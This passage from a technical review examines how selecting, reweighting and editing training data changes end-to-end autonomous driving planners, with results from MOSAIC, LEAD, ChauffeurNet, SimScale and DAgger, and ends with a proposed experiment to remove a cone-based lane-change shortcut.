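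The researchers tested the Hydra-MDP model using version 2 of the NAVSIM score. In one experiment, they added 4,000 clips from a large, unfiltered pool. In the other, they added 1,600 clips from navtrain, which already leaves out the easiest scenes.

| Selection method | Unfiltered pool | Navtrain |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding clips | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| Random | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Clips where the model is most uncertain | 73.5 | 87.8 |
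| Clips that differ most from each other | 83.6 | 89.3 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 | 90.2 |

Choosing the clips where the model was most uncertain did worse than choosing at random. On the unfiltered pool, 4,000 such clips gained only 1.5 points. A planner can be uncertain because it needs more training on a situation, but also because several paths are equally good, and adding examples of the second kind may improve it little. Choosing clips for variety gained almost as much as MOSAIC on the unfiltered pool and needs no trial training runs. On navtrain, taking the lowest-scoring clips without grouping them did about as well as MOSAIC up to about 800 clips, and worse after that.

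When MOSAIC grouped clips by written descriptions of their scenes, it matched the result of training on all of navtrain with 42% fewer clips. But these scores come from navtest, where Poh and colleagues found that most scenes lie within a few metres of a training scene. A clip can therefore raise the score because it shows a street that is also in the test. The trial runs also appear to have used the same test scenes as the final comparison, which would favour MOSAIC. Repeating the comparison on Poh and colleagues' clean split would show how much of the advantage remains, and a closed-loop test would show whether MOSAIC improves driving.

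### Mining rare scenarios

Zheng and colleagues selected data more directly. They took two scenario types on which their model did badly, one involving a lane change at a side road and the other a move from a side road onto a main road. They increased the number of training examples of each type without changing the dataset's total size.

| Scenario type | Training examples | Displacement error |
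|---|---|---|
| Lane change at a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Side road to main road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

In the second row, 1,926 more examples reduced the error by about a quarter. According to the overall curve, cutting the average error by that much would take about 4.5 times as much data, or seven million clips on top of the two million in this experiment. The difference is very large, though the comparison is rough because the curve covers all kinds of driving, not just these two types.

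Each added clip replaced another, but Zheng and colleagues report errors only for the two types that gained clips, so the table does not show whether the model got worse on the others. They also measured only open-loop error, which predicted safety poorly in their own experiments.

Mining can also create a divided dataset. If most of the extra clips came from a handful of junctions, a network could reduce its error by recognising each junction and recalling the manoeuvre recorded there. To guard against this, developers could look for the rare manoeuvre in many places and include ordinary drives through the same junctions.

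## How changing the demonstrations changes the model

Selection and weighting can only use what someone recorded. If every recorded car that pulls out to overtake completes the manoeuvre, no selection of frames will show a driver abandoning it. To supply the missing examples, developers have to change the recordings by altering how the expert drives, where the car starts or what stands in the road.

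### An expert that brakes too early

PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA expert, has access to the position of every pedestrian, including one standing behind a parked van. By default it slows down when it predicts that a pedestrian will step into its path, even if the van still hides the person from the camera. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports on a modified version that braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then in plain view. Models trained on the modified expert's driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, but the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions stayed the same, so testing the expert alone would not have revealed the improvement.

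The researchers attribute the result to the new recordings pairing braking with a pedestrian directly ahead, whereas the old ones required the model to guess where a pedestrian might appear. The adjustment also made the braking more forceful, which may itself be easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of visibility.

There is still a strong argument that the expert should react only to what the camera can see. Suppose a pedestrian hides behind one parked van in 20, and the expert brakes only for that one. The camera image is the same in all 20 cases, so the network has to give the same output for all of them. If training minimises the absolute error, the best output is the median of the expert's actions, which is not to brake. More recordings wouldn't help, because the proportion would still be one in 20. If the simulator happens to arrange the parked cars differently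 when a pedestrian is waiting, the network can do better, but only by learning the arrangement, which is a spurious cue.

Braking late does not work in every situation. On one night-time route, the trained model failed to stop for a pedestrian who was barely visible until the headlights reached them, a few frames before the collision. The researchers suspect that the expert would have braked earlier, so the recordings had no examples of a car that close to a pedestrian and still moving fast. A driver without the expert's knowledge would have to approach more slowly in the dark.

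### LEAD, an expert designed for teaching

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same principle to the whole of PDM-Lite. Their modified expert, LEAD, differs from it in several ways:

- It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the model's camera view, and the limit for road users also depends on weather and time of day.
- It drives no faster than nearby traffic, even where the speed limit is higher, because the model isn't told the limit and sees few signs.
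- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, and not only when exact speeds and positions predict a collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are, which makes it wait for bigger gaps.

To test the changes, the researchers recorded the same amount of driving in the same places and trained TransFuser++ on it without altering the network. Averaged over three training runs, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes about two kilometres long, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive's much shorter routes.

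LEAD's own driving scores are almost the same as PDM-Lite's (73 for both on Longest6 v2, and 96.8 against 97.0 on Bench2Drive), so most of the improvement must come from demonstrations that are easier to imitate. LEAD completes more Bench2Drive routes without an infraction (96.6% against 92.3%), so slightly better driving may have contributed there. The comparison covers all the changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Both benchmarks also use towns from the training data.

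The expert also knew its complete route, while TransFuser++ received only the next target point. Nguyen and colleagues removed a small module that fed this point into the planned path at the last stage, and instead gave the model the previous, current and next points together. These two changes raised the Longest6 v2 score further, to 42.1, but more than half of the total gain came from the new demonstrations. The car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered as forcefully back to the target point.

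Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the principle extends to human demonstrations. A human driver can't see through a van, but may notice a face in a side window that the camera captures in only a few pixels, or slow down for a siren that no microphone records.

### Recordings of a car off its line

A good expert rarely leaves the middle of the lane except on purpose. The car's position and heading therefore reveal which manoeuvre the expert has already chosen, and a network can learn to continue it instead of responding to the road. Shifting and rotating the recorded viewpoint weakens this link. Each altered sample shows the road as if the car had been slightly to one side or turned at an angle, and pairs that view with a path back, so the training data includes some off-centre positions from which the car returns to the lane.

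In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, these samples greatly reduced TransFuser++'s collisions with fixed objects. They only partly stopped PlanT 2.0 from treating its own rotation as a sign that the road was clear. Gerstenecker and colleagues had rotated the car by small amounts, which may be why the planner still waited at small angles and drove off at larger ones. They suggest stronger augmentation or more varied driving situations.

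Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, took the idea further at Waymo. Their network learned from about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous human driving. It received a drawing of the scene from above instead of camera images, so the researchers could move the car without having to invent a new view. They altered a recorded drive in three steps:

1. They moved the car's position at the middle of the stretch by up to half a metre in each direction and turned its heading by up to 60 degrees.
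2. They fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new position, to the original end, and discarded curves too sharp for a car to follow.
3. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would learn to recover from a swerve without learning to swerve.

Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept them on purpose, because human drivers supply almost no examples of crashes, and added penalties for bad plans. The collision penalty is

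$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing, $B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a given pixel at step $k$, and $\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another object covers it and 0 otherwise. A plan that overlaps a parked car is penalised whatever the recorded path did. In the final version, the researchers also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some supporting tasks.

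They reduced another spurious correlation by removing some of the car's past positions from the input. The network received up to eight seconds of these positions and could learn from them to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing. In half of the examples, they kept only the current position, so the network had to find the sign.

The table compares versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. All of them trained with the deleted positions.

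| Training | Recovers from a displaced start | Hits a parked car at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | never | about half the time |
| With altered drives | half the time | about half the time |
| With altered drives and penalties | half the time | about half the time |
| The same, imitation loss off for half the examples | always | 10% |

Training on altered drives taught the network to recover at lower speeds but did not noticeably improve its handling of the parked car, so Bansal and colleagues also had to change the training objective. They then tested which cues the final network used by running 20 scenes with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. It responded correctly in all of them, and later drove a real car. Yet its open-loop error on ordinary human driving was higher than that of the version trained only by imitation, which drove far worse.

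### New views of recorded streets

Moving the car is harder when the network uses cameras, because someone has to produce the view from the new position. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *SimScale* for the roughly 100,000 real training scenes in NAVSIM. They reconstructed the streets and vehicles with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can render it from new angles. They then sent the car along a different path for four seconds, so that it ended up to 20 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position, up to two metres to the side, and at up to 20 degrees to the human's heading. Other vehicles reacted according to a car-following rule. A program then supplied the correct path from the new position for the next four seconds.

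The car's position, heading and recent motion therefore vary, while the streets, the kinds of object in them and the amount of real data stay the same. The new scenes should weaken a planner's tendency to extend its past motion, because the correct path no longer continues smoothly from the recent one. However, Tian and colleagues measured driving scores, not reliance on particular cues.

The experiments used three planners and added as many as 237,000 rendered scenes to the training data. Of the three, only GTRS-Dense chooses from a fixed list of possible paths. The navhard test has two stages, one with real images of difficult scenes and one with rendered images from positions off the recorded path.

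| Planner, without → with rendered scenes | navhard, overall | Real-image stage | Rendered stage | navtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 24.4 → 30.2 | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | 38.3 → 46.9 | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 | 82.3 → 84.6 |

All three improved on both tests. The navtest gains are on real images, so they don't depend on the planner's familiarity with rendered ones. But they may depend on familiarity with the streets, because most navtest scenes are close to a training scene and each rendered view adds another view of a training street. Repeating the experiment on Poh and colleagues' clean split would separate improvements in driving from memorization of the training streets.

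A model's score also depends on which program supplies the correct path. Tian and colleagues compared two programs. One found a human path leading back to where the real driver had ended up, and the other, a rule-based planner, was free to choose another route. The rule-based planner gave every model a better overall navhard score, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Recoveries that all end in the same place add little variety as their number grows. But too much variety hurt Latent TransFuser, which outputs a single plan. Its score began to fall once rendered scenes outnumbered real ones, while DiffusionDrive, which can represent several plans, kept improving.

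Editing can also change what is in the road, as in the *ReactBench-AD* training that made ReCogDrive brake harder, or the destination, as in Zhou and colleagues' work on copied motion. Each edit affects only how the model responds to the cue it varies, so a planner trained on SimScale's displaced cars would not learn anything new about traffic cones.

### Shortcuts in generated images

Rendered images have flaws, such as blurred edges and odd shadows, that a network can learn from. SimScale's training data pairs real images with the path a human drove, and rendered images with a path a program generated from a displaced position. Any visible trace of rendering therefore predicts that the car is displaced. Xing and colleagues found the same problem in pooled robot recordings, and the comma.ai policy that steered by the distortion in simulated views had learned a similar shortcut.

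The rendered stage of navhard cannot expose this shortcut, because its images also come from displaced positions. A planner that steered back whenever an image looked artificial might do well there. DiffusionDrive gained 6.3 points on the rendered stage and 0.8 on the real-image stage. The larger gain on the rendered stage is consistent with the shortcut, but also with the intended effect, since only that stage tests recovery. One remedy would be to add renderings of some original human drives, from their true positions, to the training data, so that an artificial look no longer means the car is displaced.

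Poor image quality lowered GTRS-Dense's scores. Tian and colleagues normally discarded poor reconstructions. When they trained the model on scenes from these reconstructions instead of the same number of scenes from good ones, its navhard score was 0.1 to 1.6 points lower in all eight comparisons.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem in another way when they combined CARLA images with real recordings. They used the simulated images only to teach the network to recognise objects and roads, without a path to imitate, and phased them out during the first quarter of training. They did this because LEAD drives differently from a human, but the precaution also prevents the network from linking an artificial look to an action. The planner's score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM version 1 and from 28.3 to 31.4 on version 2.

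### Data from the model's own driving

All these methods require someone to guess which situations the model will get into. DAgger finds them automatically by letting the model drive, and an expert then labels them. Zhong and colleagues used DAgger to train SimLingo further, and found that the labels from their expert, PDM-Lite, were often poor. They calculated that if the car had followed PDM-Lite's plan from the moments before SimLingo's collisions, it would still have crashed in about 30% of cases. PDM-Lite usually responds to danger by braking along its fixed route, which fails when there is no longer room to stop.

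The researchers made three changes. Their expert can also steer around the danger, and it checks each option in a short simulation. It takes over only when it is close to running out of safe plans, so SimLingo gets into real difficulty first. Like LEAD, it also ignores road users that SimLingo's camera cannot see. If the vehicle that caused a crash was out of view, the researchers discarded the frames before the takeover and kept only the recovery.

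| | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite driving by itself | 97.0 | 92.3% |
| New expert driving by itself | 93.4 | 81.8% |
| SimLingo before further training | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| SimLingo after DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.9 | 66.7% |
| SimLingo after DAgger with the new expert | 90.3 | 73.5% |

The new expert drove worse than PDM-Lite but trained a better model. With PDM-Lite as the expert, DAgger did not raise the success rate, so collecting data under the model's own driving was not enough. The comparison slightly favours the new expert because only its version used the improved timing of takeovers. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the success rate by 3.6 to 4.6 points, or eight to ten of the 220 routes. On Longest6 v2, the full method doubled SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 44.

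DAgger needs an expert that can supply the correct action at any moment, which is easy to arrange in CARLA but hard on a real road. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) avoids the need for such an expert in models that forecast the paths of road users. It lets the model drift on its own predictions, then trains it to return to the recorded future. This requires no new labels, but the recorded future may be a poor target if the drift has changed the right response.

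Closed-loop reinforcement learning rewards the model for the results of its driving instead of training it to match the expert's answer. A car that stays stopped at a green light makes no progress and gets little reward, however well its behaviour matches the recordings. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that a simple planner trained this way coped much better with disturbances to its actions than a leading planner trained by open-loop imitation, and needed less data. Training a large camera-based network this way takes a lot of computing time, because the network has to process every step of a very long period of trial and error. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning only for a small teacher that receives object positions. The camera-based model then learns from the teacher through DAgger.

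Both approaches target cues that depend on the car's own behaviour. When a model pulls out in front of oncoming traffic, it creates an example that PlanT 2.0's recordings lacked, in which the car has turned but the road isn't clear. But neither approach changes what the simulator puts on the road. If cones appear only at blocked lanes, the model will never meet a cone that it should ignore, however long it drives.

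### A worked case: the cone shortcut

PlanT 2.0 changes lane for cones, whether or not anything blocks its way. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not retrain the planner to remove this habit, so what follows is a design for an experiment and not a result. The new recordings would need to include these situations:

| Situation to record | Expert's response | Rule that it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cones in the next lane or on the verge | drive on | "cone, so change lane" |
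| A sign or another obstacle in the lane, without cones | steer around it | "no cone, so stay in lane" |
| Roadworks with the sign, cones and spacing varied separately | steer around them | reliance on any one part |
| The same obstacle at many distances and speeds | a gentle or sharp lane change, or a stop | one memorised path |
| The car already turned out, with traffic approaching | brake or return | "turned, so the road is clear" |

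Suppose the original data has 1,000 clips of standard roadworks and 1,000 of an open lane. The cone rule fits all 2,000. If curators replace 200 of the roadworks clips with clips of obstacles without cones, and 200 of the open-lane clips with clips of cones beside an open lane, the cone rule is wrong in 400 clips, or 20%. A rule based on whether something occupies the lane still fits all 2,000. Curators don't need to remove the correlation entirely, because on real roads cones usually do mark a blocked lane, sometimes before the obstacle comes into view.

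The expert and the planner's input have to change as well. PDM-Lite avoids roadworks by shifting a stretch of its route sideways in advance, so starting the car closer would not by itself produce a suitable path. The expert would have to plan from wherever the car is, and stop if no path fits. The only static objects in PlanT 2.0's input list are from construction sites. Unless the researchers add the new obstacles to that list, the expert will steer around things the planner cannot detect, and the recordings will again contain actions without a visible cause. Each situation should also appear in several towns and kinds of weather. If all the harmless cones stood in one town, the planner could learn to ignore cones only in that town.

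A second planner should train on a dataset of the same size, with 400 clips replaced by clips of ordinary roadworks and open lanes at new locations. Without this comparison, an improvement could be due to the new locations alone. Both planners need several training runs with different random seeds.

The paired routes in Fail2Drive are a natural test because they include roadworks without cones and roadworks in a neighbouring lane. But Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on the benchmark's scenarios and objects, and two rows of the table nearly copy them. Researchers would have to train on other arrangements, such as cones on the verge and obstacles from a different source, or use the benchmark's toolbox to build a separate test, which could also include more pairs of each kind.

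The curated planner should steer around roadworks without cones, where the original scored zero, and still handle the standard ones. It should drive straight past roadworks in the next lane. It should also avoid obstacles of kinds and at distances absent from its training. If it avoids only the kinds it trained on, it has learned a longer list of cues rather than a general rule about blocked lanes. If the comparison planner does equally well, the cones off the path did not cause the improvement.
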